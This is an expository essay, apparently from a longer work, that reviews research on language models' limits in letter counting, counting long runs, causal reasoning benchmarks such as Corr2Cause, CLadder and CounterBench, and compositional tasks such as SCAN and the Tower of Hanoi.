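The newest large test, from October 2026, compares English words with random strings of the same length. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models with 2 to 32 billion weights how many letters a string contains in total, not how many times one letter occurs. The scores below are with reasoning switched off and four solved examples in the prompt.

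| Model | English words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion weights | 75.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 79.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 91.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 94.5% | 98.0% |

All but the smallest model counted letters more accurately in random strings than in English words, the opposite of what we would expect if they relied on familiar words. This is probably because tokenizers have few long tokens that match random letters. A token covered an average of 1.9 letters in a random string and 3.2 in an English word, so fewer letters were hidden inside each token of a random string. When models miscounted an English word, they were typically off by one. Gemma 4, for example, counted 11 letters in "undeclared", which has ten and is split into the tokens *unde*, *cl* and *ared*.

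Larni and colleagues also report that accuracy on English words, without examples or reasoning, fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. This seems to contradict CharBench, where the number of tokens hardly mattered. But words of six or more tokens are also much longer, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of token count.

A program generated the random strings, so no model can have memorised the answers. Several models scored above 90%, and accuracy rose steadily with size within the Qwen3.5 family. The test did not include the leading closed models, but it would be surprising if they did worse.

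Switching on reasoning raised Qwen3.6's accuracy to 100% on both kinds of string. But with four examples in the prompt, reasoning lowered its accuracy at recognising palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6%. The best model scored 6.75%, even with reasoning, when asked to extract the text between two numbered character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words.

### Long runs of the same letter

Models can also miscount when no spelling is involved. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a, a", and asked how many there were. They started with one item and added one at a time until the model was clearly failing. A model's counting capacity is the length beyond which it is wrong more often than right. The first version of the study, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May), called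 a similar measure Stable Counting Capacity.

Every model whose limit could be determined lost count, typically at around 50 items. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on got the furthest, reaching 627. GPT-4 reached 46, GPT-5 reached 101 and Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Newer models are not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 got past 600, but Opus 5 reached 179 at most. The median rose from 35 for the four models from 2023 to 56 for models released in 2026, while the amount of text that a typical model can take in grew about 80-fold.

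Accuracy fell fairly abruptly in repeated scans of ten models, typically from 80% to 20% over a range about a tenth the size of the model's capacity. The symbols matter too. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§).

Written reasoning helps a lot with "strawberry", but it made no difference to the typical model here. When Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, although the models wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Their explanation is that a written note helps only if the model can match it to a place in the text. In a row of identical items, a model that has written "47" has no way to identify the 47th item.

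A program could count the row instantly, but the model may make mistakes if it has to copy the row into the program first. The two models tested on copying made exact copies only of rows up to a few hundred items long. Mathematical results on related tasks, such as parity (deciding whether a count is odd or even), don't predict where a released model will fail, so the limit has to be measured.

### Verdicts on counting letters

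| Claim | Conditions | Verdict | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models miscount the r's in "strawberry" (2024) | No tools | Undecided: near-perfect scores, but models have probably trained on the question | Right answers within about a year; the cause is still open |
| Models miscount a given letter in ordinary words (2024) | No tools | Undecided: 89% for GPT-4o's immediate answers, on a test that may reward answering "1"; perfect scores for later models on one word, "blueberry" | Still open |
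| Models miscount the letters of invented words | Immediate answer | Dissolved for the total number of letters; undecided for one given letter, where the only evidence is hand-picked failures | About two years at most for the total, counted from the 2024 question |
| Models lose count of long runs of identical items (May 2026) | No tools, with or without written reasoning | Persisting: no measured limit above 627 items | Still open after seven months |

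The last verdict is "persisting" rather than "partly dissolved" because Dai and Fan already acknowledged in their original report that models count short runs correctly. Their list includes GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 but not GPT-6.

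## Causal reasoning, tested with questions generated by rule

Programs can write and mark questions about cause and effect because the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have turned causal reasoning into mathematics. Marcus's prompts about leaking bottles and hydrochloric acid had tested causal knowledge only a few questions at a time. From 2023, researchers used programs to generate thousands of causal questions, and leading models now score above 90% on the best-known set. In October 2026, however, a group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst reported that a simple statistical program that does not model causes scores 87% on the same set.

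### Chocolate and Nobel prizes

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association is about which things tend to occur together. Intervention is about what would happen if somebody changed something. Counterfactuals are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, probably because wealth promotes both. If so, wealth is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things go together even if neither affects the other. A small model in *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) shows how the levels of causal reasoning differ. Each imaginary country gets three fair coin tosses. The first decides whether the country is rich. A country eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and its second toss lands heads, and it has many laureates if it is rich and its third toss lands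 heads. The eight possible results are equally likely.

- **Association.** A country eats a lot of chocolate in two of the eight results, and in one of those two it also has many laureates. The chance of many laureates is therefore 1/2 among chocolate-loving countries. Among the others it is 1/6.
- **Intervention.** Suppose a law made every country eat a lot of chocolate. The rich countries whose third coin landed heads would still be the only ones with many laureates, so the chance would be 2/8, or 1/4, exactly as it was before the law.
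- **Counterfactual.** Take a country that eats a lot of chocolate and has many laureates. Had it eaten little, it would certainly still have had many, because it must be rich and its third coin must have landed heads.

In a second world, chocolate really does produce laureates. A quarter of countries eat a lot of it, and half of those have many laureates, compared with a sixth of the rest. The chocolate law would double a country's chance of having many laureates in this world and do nothing in the first. But a survey would find the same numbers in both, so it could not show which world we live in, however many countries it covered. The causal hierarchy theorem is the general result that observations do not settle what an intervention would do without some assumption about what causes what.

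### The case that language models cannot be causal

The theorem seems to rule out causal reasoning in a system that learns only by observing text. Pearl dismissed large models on social media, writing, "These models are castles in the air. They have no foundations whatsoever."

Zečević and colleagues shared Pearl's doubts but noticed that text contains causal facts people have already worked out, as well as records of events. Someone can learn that it gets colder as you climb by taking thermometer readings up a mountain or by reading about it on Wikipedia. A language model learns the second way, so it can pick up the results of experiments without running any. This is why the researchers call the models "causal parrots". They state that language models "cannot be causal" and conjecture that a model gets a causal question right only when its training text contained the relevant fact.

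Part of this claim depends on definition. If being causal means containing explicit equations for how causes produce effects, no test score could show that a language model is causal, just as no score could refute Bender and Koller on meaning. The conjecture about training text is more testable, but Zečević and colleagues admit that two of the three requirements for proving it are nearly infeasible: tracing where each fact in the training text came from, and showing that reciting it was the best way to reduce the training error.

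The paper's own experiments don't fit the conjecture very well. On 20 puzzles of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 got 9 right and GPT-4 got all 20. GPT-4's score is limited evidence, because answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%, and GPT-4 may have trained on an earlier version of the questions. But after a few worked examples, GPT-4 also got all 15 questions right in a set of short causal chains, some of them about invented things called quabs, blaongs and wahrgs. It couldn't have learned what a quab causes from its training text, so it must have learned something more general, such as the rule that causes chain together. Applying a general rule to new terms is a good part of what people mean by reasoning.

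The hierarchy theorem limits what anyone can discover about causes from observations alone. Such puzzles specify what causes what, which supplies the assumptions that observations lack, so the theorem doesn't imply that language models will fail on them either.

### Recalled facts and formal inference

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways to answer a causal question correctly. One is to draw on knowledge from experience, such as that touching a hot stove burns. The other is to apply rules that hold for any subject, such as that two things can be correlated without either causing the other. Jin, Liu and colleagues point out that most earlier research on language models, including work by Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, had treated the models as a store of causal knowledge.

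Most critics grant that the models have a store of causal knowledge. In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) judged that models could already answer questions from existing causal knowledge, as a panel of experts would, but could not yet discover new knowledge or answer precisely enough for high-stakes decisions. But when Zečević and colleagues asked models to reproduce causal relations that experts agree on, GPT-4 did about as badly as its predecessors.

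The claimed limitation is therefore mainly about inference. To test it, researchers need questions that a model can't answer from memory, and they usually generate them with a program that invents the variables.

### Working out causes from correlations

Jin and colleagues built such a test, Corr2Cause, in June 2023. Each of its roughly 208,000 questions describes a closed system of two to six variables with names like A and B, lists which of them correlate and which are independent, and proposes a causal relation. The task is to determine whether the relation must hold.

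Suppose that A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. If C caused both A and B, or if influence ran from A through C to B, then A and B would correlate. So A and B must each cause C, and "A directly causes C" is valid. Suppose instead that all three correlate, but A and B become independent once we know C. Influence could run from A through C to B, or from B through C to A, or C could cause both. "A directly causes C" is true in only one of these cases, so it is invalid. With six variables there can be many arrangements to rule out, but a standard method, the PC algorithm, does it step by step.

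Only about 15% of the proposed relations in the test are valid, so a program that always answers "no" is right 85% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, Jin and colleagues used the F1 score, which is zero for such a program. F1 is calculated from precision, the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall, the share of the valid relations that it finds. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so F1 is high only if both are high.

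GPT-4 had a precision of 20.92% and a recall of 47.66%, for an F1 score of 29.08. In a hundred questions, it would find about 7 of the 15 valid relations and wrongly accept about 27 others. Random guessing scored 20.38. One of the smaller GPT-3 models scored 26.43, less than three points below GPT-4, by answering "yes" to every question. BART MNLI scored highest of the 17 models, at 33.38. It is far smaller than GPT-4 and had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

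Models fine-tuned on Corr2Cause questions scored well, but their scores fell sharply when the wording or variable names changed. RoBERTa, another small model, scored 94.74 after fine-tuning. Its score fell to 55.45 when Jin and colleagues reworded the proposed relations without changing their meaning, and to 67.87 when they instead renamed the variables A, B and C to Z, Y and X. The renaming lowered a large GPT-2's score from 94.29 to 31.99. Such changes would hardly affect anyone who had learned the method, so these models had mostly learned surface patterns in the questions.

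Later gains came from leading models through the PC algorithm. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) asked for one step at a time and fed each answer into the next question. This improved all five models they tried, and the results held up under rewording and renaming. In *Structured Thinking Matters*, Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025) had the open model Qwen3-32B build a graph of the correlations before answering, which raised its F1 from 32.71 to 48.26.

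Reasoning models did much better. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tested o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and got an F1 of 66.28 with a single prompt. The score rose to 83.83 when they split the task into four prompts and used a short program to carry each result over to the next. Even the single prompt named the PC algorithm and listed its steps, so the gain over GPT-4's 29.08 may come partly from better instructions as well as a better model.

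With the staged prompts, o3-mini answered 95.3% of the questions correctly, but always answering "no" would score about 85%. The model found 77.8% of the valid relations and, judging from the published figures, rejected about 98.6% of the invalid ones. At those rates, it would score about 88% on a test with equal numbers of each, just short of the mark. It identified the linked variables almost perfectly. Nearly all its errors came at the end, when it had to decide whether the proposed relation held in every arrangement that was still possible.

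Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar used the original test questions, which had been public for two years, and did not try reworded ones. This is a serious gap, because rewording exposed the weakness of the fine-tuned models. The newest models would probably do better than o3-mini, but that is a guess until somebody tests them on new questions with new wording.

### CLadder and the random forest

Zhijing Jin and another group of colleagues also released CLadder in 2023. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes it, each item combines a causal graph (a diagram with arrows from causes to effects), a question about the graph, a program that computes the answer, and templates that turn these into a short story. The story describes which things affect which, gives some probabilities and ends with a yes-or-no question. The ten question types span Pearl's three levels. Because CLadder is a generator, anyone can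 use it to produce new questions that no model has seen.

In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions and tested several generations of models on them. The results below are for the whole set and for three of the ten question types. Guessing would give the right answer about 50% of the time.

| System | All questions | Average effect of an intervention | Counterfactuals with no element of chance | Collider bias |
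|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | 74.9% | 52.1% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 98.5% | 67.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 76.3% | 94.2% | 62.2% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 91.7% | 99.6% | 88.9% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | 81.4% | 96.2% | 70.1% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning on | 94.7% | 99.6% | 94.0% | 94.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 63.9% | 97.3% | 63.2% | 50.0% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 96.8% | 48.6% | 100% |

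The GPT models' scores improved over three years, but the random forest in the last row casts doubt on whether this shows the limitation disappearing. A random forest is a set of simple decision trees that vote on the answer. Clarke and colleagues trained theirs on other CLadder questions and gave it only surface features, such as the length of the text, whether it contains words like "increase" or "not", and whether the first probability is larger than the second. The random forest had no information about the graph, yet it beat every GPT model that ran without reasoning.

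It could do this because the generator leaves patterns in the questions. Many questions about interventions state the chance of an outcome first without the treatment and then with it. Comparing these two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" nearly always gives the right answer, even when the question contains as many as seven numbers. In the chocolate example, the same comparison, of 1/6 with 1/2, wrongly suggests that chocolate produces laureates. This mistake rarely leads to a wrong answer in CLadder, so a model that relies only on association can do well on questions about interventions.

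The collider questions are even easier to game, because their wording alone reveals the answer. A collider is a common effect of two causes. If restaurants survive thanks to good food or a good location, then among the survivors, the ones with bad food will tend to have good locations, although neither affects the other. CLadder's collider questions are about whether one cause affects the other. The answer is always "no", or "yes" if the question is whether one cause does *not* affect the other.

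Such patterns are hard to spot. The CLadder paper had replaced the nouns with nonsense words and reported almost no change in scores. An earlier study of shortcuts had rated CLadder among the tests least vulnerable to them.

Clarke and colleagues then removed text from the questions. Removing the background and the description of the graph lowered five leading models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, although nobody can solve such a problem formally without knowing what affects what. In separate trials, the researchers deleted the first probability, the second or all of them. This made the answer impossible to calculate, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Small changes could also have large effects. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but it was wrong nearly every time when the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On an almost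 identical question about other things, it was right only 8% of the time even with no words deleted.

They conclude that the models have most likely trained on CLadder data and learned its patterns.

### Does the critique hold up?

Clarke and colleagues claim that a high score on CLadder does not establish causal reasoning, and the random forest result alone proves this. They also claim that the models score well because they have been exposed to CLadder, but the evidence for this is indirect. CLadder data has been copied into many public places, and newer models, which are more likely to have seen it, do better, though they also do better on most other things. Four open models that started between 52% and 64% all passed 94% after fine-tuning on 16,000 examples, which shows that exposure would be enough to produce high scores but not that it happened. The closest thing to direct evidence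 is a report, cited by Clarke and colleagues, that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked.

Some of the paper's own results suggest otherwise. OLMo-3.1-32B, which the paper included because it had probably not been trained on CLadder, still scored 97.3% on questions about the average effect of an intervention. Comparing two numbers is obvious enough that a model can try it without training on CLadder, and it is the correct method in graphs without a confounder.

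A model that had learned the patterns in CLadder's question generator should do best on the collider questions, as the random forest did. But GPT-5.2 scored 58.6% on them even with reasoning on, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.7%. Both models scored above 90% overall, but apparently not because they knew CLadder's patterns thoroughly.

The counterfactual questions best distinguish following the rules from applying remembered patterns. The story's rules involve no chance in these questions, and surface features didn't help the random forest, which scored 48.6%. GPT-5.5 scored 70.1% with reasoning off and 94.0% with it on. A remembered pattern can be applied without working through the story, so the 24-point gain from reasoning suggests that the model was following the rules. This isn't proof, because a language model could have picked up subtler patterns than a random forest can.

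The deletion experiments are better evidence about CLadder than about the models. If the graph can be removed from most questions without much harm, most questions don't test whether a model uses the graph. A model that can reason may still take a shortcut when one exists. When a question has become unsolvable but the model must still answer yes or no, it is sensible to fall back on what is plausible in everyday life. The "hard-working" result is more damaging, at least for GPT-5.2, because no sound method depends on that word.

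### CounterBench, where the results disagree

For their last argument, Clarke and colleagues used CounterBench as a control. *CounterBench* (2025), by Chen, Singh and colleagues, introduced this set of 1,200 counterfactual questions, which use invented names. A simple question describes a chain of five to nine events, in which Ziklo causes Kelp, Kelp causes something else, and so on, then asks whether the last event would have occurred without the first. Harder questions change several events at once or add a confounder. The correct answer to half the questions is "yes".

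On this test, the commercial models that Clarke and colleagues tried scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing. They describe the prompt as a "one-word prompt", so these scores are mostly for immediate answers. GPT-4o's result is close to the 52.8% that Chen and colleagues had found with an ordinary prompt. When that earlier study let GPT-4o write out its reasoning in set steps, it scored 75.8%. With a more detailed procedure, in which the model lists the causal links, applies the change, follows its effects forward and checks the result, GPT-4o scored 89.4% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 91.8%.

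Written reasoning can't explain everything, because Clarke and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on and got 50.3%. Two months earlier, in *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) had reported 83.57% for GPT-5.5 on CounterBench. The six models they tested scored between 76.74% and 85.71%. The 33-point gap for the same model on the same test is far too big to be luck.

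The most likely cause is the way the questions were asked. Chen and colleagues found that several models scored exactly 50% on most question types because they gave the same answer every time, so those scores are weak evidence of how the models would do if they understood the task. The wording may encourage this. Concluding that the last event would not have occurred without the first requires assuming that no event in the chain has any other cause, and "Ziklo causes Kelp" doesn't state that. A careful reader could decide that Kelp might have happened anyway and treat every question the same way. The two doctoral students who scored 97.75% on a sample had first practised and discussed the conventions. A count of each model's "yes" and "no" answers would show whether repeating one answer explains its scores.

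The random forest got 79.1% on CounterBench without following the chain, so this test has surface patterns of its own. Even a score in the eighties is only a little better than that.

Chen and colleagues traced 86% of the mistakes in written solutions to the step where the model works out the consequences, and accuracy fell as the number of events grew. Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) likewise argue in *CauSim* that language models struggle as a system gets larger, even when the question spells out every mechanism. They had models write small simulated worlds as computer programs, which can be run to answer any causal question about those worlds, and trained models on the results. The gains carried over to medical material and to tests built by others, and the trained models beat larger models from the same family that lacked this training. This suggests that the difficulty comes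 more from lack of practice than from lack of size.

### Open-ended "what if" questions

Few real causal questions come with a list of variables. Wang and colleagues collected 220 broad causal questions from sites such as Quora and *xkcd What If*, for example what would have happened if American women had flown combat missions in the Second World War. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models tested, at 64.62%. The same six models scored about 90% to 93% on IfQA, an older test of hypothetical questions with short factual answers.

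The questions have no correct answers, so the 64.62% is based on marks given by another language model, GPT-5.4. It broke each response into causal links, checked whether the text clearly supported them, then graded the response against a list of requirements, with instructions to choose the lower mark when in doubt. One response about the pilots got 3 out of 10 on the first requirement because it didn't explain what earlier change in American history would have made the policy possible, although the question hadn't asked for this. A second judge from a different company ranked the models in the same order, so the marking is consistent. But without scores for human experts, nobody can say what a good mark would be.

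### Verdicts on causal reasoning

The evidence is strongest for counterfactuals in which the question states every rule. GPT-5.5 passes the 90% mark on new questions of this kind that the random forest fails on. CounterBench, the control meant to confirm this result, gives 84% in one study and 50% in another, so the claim remains undecided. CounterBench's own claim counts as persisting because Chen and colleagues had already reported both the failures and the success of their guided procedure.

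| Claim | Conditions | Verdict | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models cannot be causal (2023) | Any | None: no score could refute it as stated | – |
| Models cannot infer causes from correlations (June 2023) | No tools | Undecided: about 88% on a balanced test for a small 2025 model with staged prompts; no reworded questions | Still open after 42 months |
| Models cannot reliably answer CLadder's questions (2023) | Reasoning off | Persisting: 84.4% at best, for GPT-5.6 Sol | Still open after about three years |
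| The same | Reasoning on | Undecided: up to 94.7%, but surface patterns alone give 87% | Still open |
| Models do no better than chance on CounterBench (February 2025) | No guided procedure | Persisting at the 90% mark: 85.7% at best, with a conflicting result near 50% | Still open after 22 months |
| Models give weak answers to open-ended "what if" questions (August 2026) | Free text | None: the score is not a success rate | – |

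Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping future generators private, or at least reporting a simple program's score next to the language models'. It would also help if half the questions contained a confounder strong enough to make the obvious comparison give the wrong answer, as it does with chocolate and Nobel prizes. A model that relied only on association would then score about 50%, and one that could work out the effect of an intervention would score noticeably higher.

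## Combining known parts, tested on held-out and longer combinations

CounterBench's questions were chains in which one invented event causes the next, and models got more of them wrong as the chains grew longer. Critics have made a broader complaint about neural networks since at least 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that they learn associations and cannot systematically combine known parts. A person who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean can follow the command "jump twice" the first time they hear it. In a toy language that researchers use to test networks, the correct response is the action sequence JUMP JUMP. The ability to work out a whole from its parts and how they fit together is called compositionality.

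Researchers use "compositionality" for several abilities. One is understanding a new combination, such as "jump twice" when the model has only seen "jump" alone. Another is carrying out a long chain of familiar steps without a mistake. A third is joining two facts learned in separate places, for example to name the chemical element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (He died at 86, and element 86 is radon.) A model can be good at one of these and poor at another.

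### New combinations in a toy language

Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced the toy language, SCAN, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. SCAN has 13 words, and each command translates into exactly one sequence of actions.

| Command | Correct output |
|---|---|
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

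SCAN's grammar produces 20,910 commands, so Lake and Baroni could choose exactly which ones to train a network on and which to hold back. They did this more than a year before GPT-2, using recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary. They tried 180 versions, each trained from random weights on SCAN alone.

| Commands held back for the test | Best network's accuracy |
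|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Those needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which training showed only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", which training showed only by itself | 1.2% |

The networks could combine parts when their training data included similar combinations. One of them scored about 93% on new commands after seeing only 4% of the total. The gap between their results on "turn left" and "jump" shows that they relied on having seen an action in many different commands. The action LTURN also occurs in the output for "walk left" and many other commands, whereas the network had seen JUMP only as the output for "jump".

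Lake and Baroni found that "jump" was also isolated inside the network. The network stored "run" close to "look", with a similarity of 0.73, where 1 means the same direction, but the closest command to "jump" scored only 0.15. Learning "run twice" therefore didn't help the network with "jump twice". Adding eight combinations with "jump" to the training set raised accuracy on the others to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. Even the successes with "turn left" were inconsistent, as one network got "jump right and turn left twice" right but the shorter "jump right and turn left" wrong.

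From this they concluded that the networks of the day could not extract systematic rules from examples. They suggested changes to training and design that might help, and did not rule out that future networks could. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reported that a follow-up by Baroni and others confirmed the failure on new splits that rearranged familiar words, and that convolutional networks, another design, did better but made errors that followed no rule. In April 2019, *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* described a changed recurrent network that learned from SCAN alone, with no outside text, and did substantially better than the standard ones. So the failure depended at least partly on the network's design.

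### Breaking the command into pieces

Three years later, Google researchers gave SCAN to a language model without training it on the commands at all. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a version of GPT-3 called code-davinci-002 and a procedure with two stages:

1. **Split the command.** A prompt shows eight long commands broken into shorter ones, then gives the new command. The model might split "look around right thrice and walk" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk".
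2. **Solve the pieces in order.** A second prompt shows 14 commands with their translations worked out. The model then translates the new pieces one by one, and each answer joins the prompt before the next piece. By the time the model reaches "look around right thrice", it has the answer for "look around right" in front of it and only needs to repeat that three times.

On the split with longer outputs, where the best recurrent network had scored 20.8%, GPT-3 scored 99.7%, making 13 mistakes in the whole test set. Without the first stage, which splits the command, it scored 16.2%, even though it still had the 14 worked translations and still wrote out its reasoning. An earlier version, code-davinci-001, scored only 60.7% with the full procedure.

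SCAN had been public since 2017 and may have been in GPT-3's training data. But memorised answers would have helped with either prompt, so they can't explain the jump from 16% to nearly 100%.

The result shows that a language model can translate SCAN commands, but it doesn't answer Lake and Baroni's question, which was what a network can learn from SCAN's training commands alone. In their networks' training data, "jump" appeared only by itself. GPT-3 had already been trained on a vast number of English sentences containing "jump" and "twice", so the combination was hardly new to it. Zhou and colleagues also chose the 14 translations to cover everything that SCAN's words can mean, and their eight examples of splitting commands showed GPT-3 the method that a recurrent network would have had to discover.

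Length was also less of a problem for GPT-3. It wrote repetitions in shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2, and a script expanded them, so it never had to write 48 actions in a row. Many of the recurrent networks' errors came from stopping at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni forced their best network to produce outputs of the right length, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. But Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3 could expand the shorthand with 99.7% accuracy after a few examples, so the script probably didn't hide a serious weakness.

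An invented verb would make a fairer test for a model that already knows English. The tester could explain that "dax" means the action DAX, ask for "dax around left after walk twice", and repeat this with a few hundred such verbs and commands.

The splitting procedure did less well on a task that looks even simpler, joining the last letters of the words in a list. GPT-3 got 94% of four-word lists right but only 74% of twelve-word lists. In most of its mistakes it dropped or doubled a letter while building the answer, so it was using the right method but making errors in carrying it out.

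### Chains of many steps

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied such slips in GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They used multiplication, a logic puzzle about which owner and pet belong in which house, and a problem in which the model must pick the numbers from a list that give the largest total, without taking two adjacent numbers. From the list 3, 5, 3, it should take both 3s and leave the 5.

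To compare such different tasks, they drew each problem as a computation graph, in which each value is a point and arrows run to it from the values that produce it. For 7 × 49, the starting points are the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, which supplies the final digit 3 and a carried 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carried 6 makes 34, and putting 34 in front of the 3 gives 343. The longest path runs from the digits through 63, the carried 6 and 34 to 343, so the graph is four steps deep. Its width is roughly the number of values the solver must keep track of at once.

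On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to nearly zero on the largest. The drop in GPT-4's multiplication between three and four digits is one example. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products, 142,000 list problems and 41,000 logic puzzles. It was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every step of the working. Networks sometimes learn a general method very late in training, so the researchers also spent $90,000 continuing the multiplication training long after the scores had levelled off, but GPT-3 still did not learn one.

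They concluded that the models match pieces of a problem to pieces of computations they remember. The problems that GPT-3 solved contained more partial computations from its training data than the ones it missed. This fits their account, but it would also be true of a network that had learned the rule imperfectly and was more reliable on cases like those in its training data. Stronger evidence is that 82.3% of the correct answers to products of a four-digit and a two-digit number came with at least one mistake in the written working, so the model can't have got those answers just by following its own steps.

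### How small errors add up

Dziri and colleagues also made a mathematical argument about long chains of steps in general. It starts from the formula used for close carries in long sums. If each step independently goes wrong with probability ε, and a chain that goes wrong never recovers, then n steps succeed with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ.

| Error rate per step | Longest chain with at least 90% success | Success over 1,000 steps |
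|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 steps | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 105 steps | 37% |
| 0.01% | 1,053 steps | 90% |

For any fixed error rate per step, the chance of success falls towards zero as the chain of steps grows, and Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign that language models may be inherently limited. But the argument sets no lower limit on the error rate, and it isn't specific to neural networks. The same formula applies to a person doing sums on paper, who avoids the decline by checking their work.

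A second version of the argument allows for recovery. Let c be the chance, at each step, that a chain that has gone wrong gets back on course. As the chain grows, the chance of success then levels off at no more than c / (c + ε) instead of falling to zero. Dziri and colleagues assumed that c is tiny, because a model that doesn't check its work can only recover by luck, but c can be higher for a model that does check. If ε is 1% and c is 9%, the limit is 90%.

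Reasoning models, which often go back over their own work, have managed far longer chains of steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a controlled task a model could carry out. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it couldn't write out its reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

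The same experiments showed that the assumption of independent errors was wrong for ordinary models and underestimated how many errors they would make. These models made more mistakes when the text they were reading already contained their own earlier ones. Larger models were no better in this respect, but training models to reason removed the problem.

### Apple's puzzles and the argument over them

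In June 2025, Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning models also break down. They used four puzzles that they could make harder one piece at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of coloured checkers and rebuilding stacks of blocks.

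The models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on, had to list every move without using tools. Each did well on small puzzles, but its accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to fall at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they were mostly well under the length limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", and newspapers reported on the work.

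Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus. He correctly pointed out that the models had scored zero on some River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, since six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. The Apple team dropped those puzzles from a revised version of their paper that November.

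Lawsen's objection about length was weaker. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the solution with 12 disks but not with 13, and one model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Length accounts for failures on the largest puzzles, which the Apple team also dropped, but not for failures at eight disks, where the solution takes roughly 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepted that the trouble began well below the limit and suggested that the models were choosing to stop early. But Shojaee and colleagues had checked every move, and the first illegal one typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. Saving space would explain a solution that was cut off or abbreviated, but not one with an illegal move.

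Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. The models did this with what he called very high accuracy, though he couldn't afford enough trials to measure a rate. The program is a standard exercise for beginners, so the models may well have memorized it. The result shows that they could produce the method, but Shojaee and colleagues had asked whether they could carry it out without running code. Under the rules for verdicts, a program counts as an aid, which the claim excluded.

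### Retests on newer models

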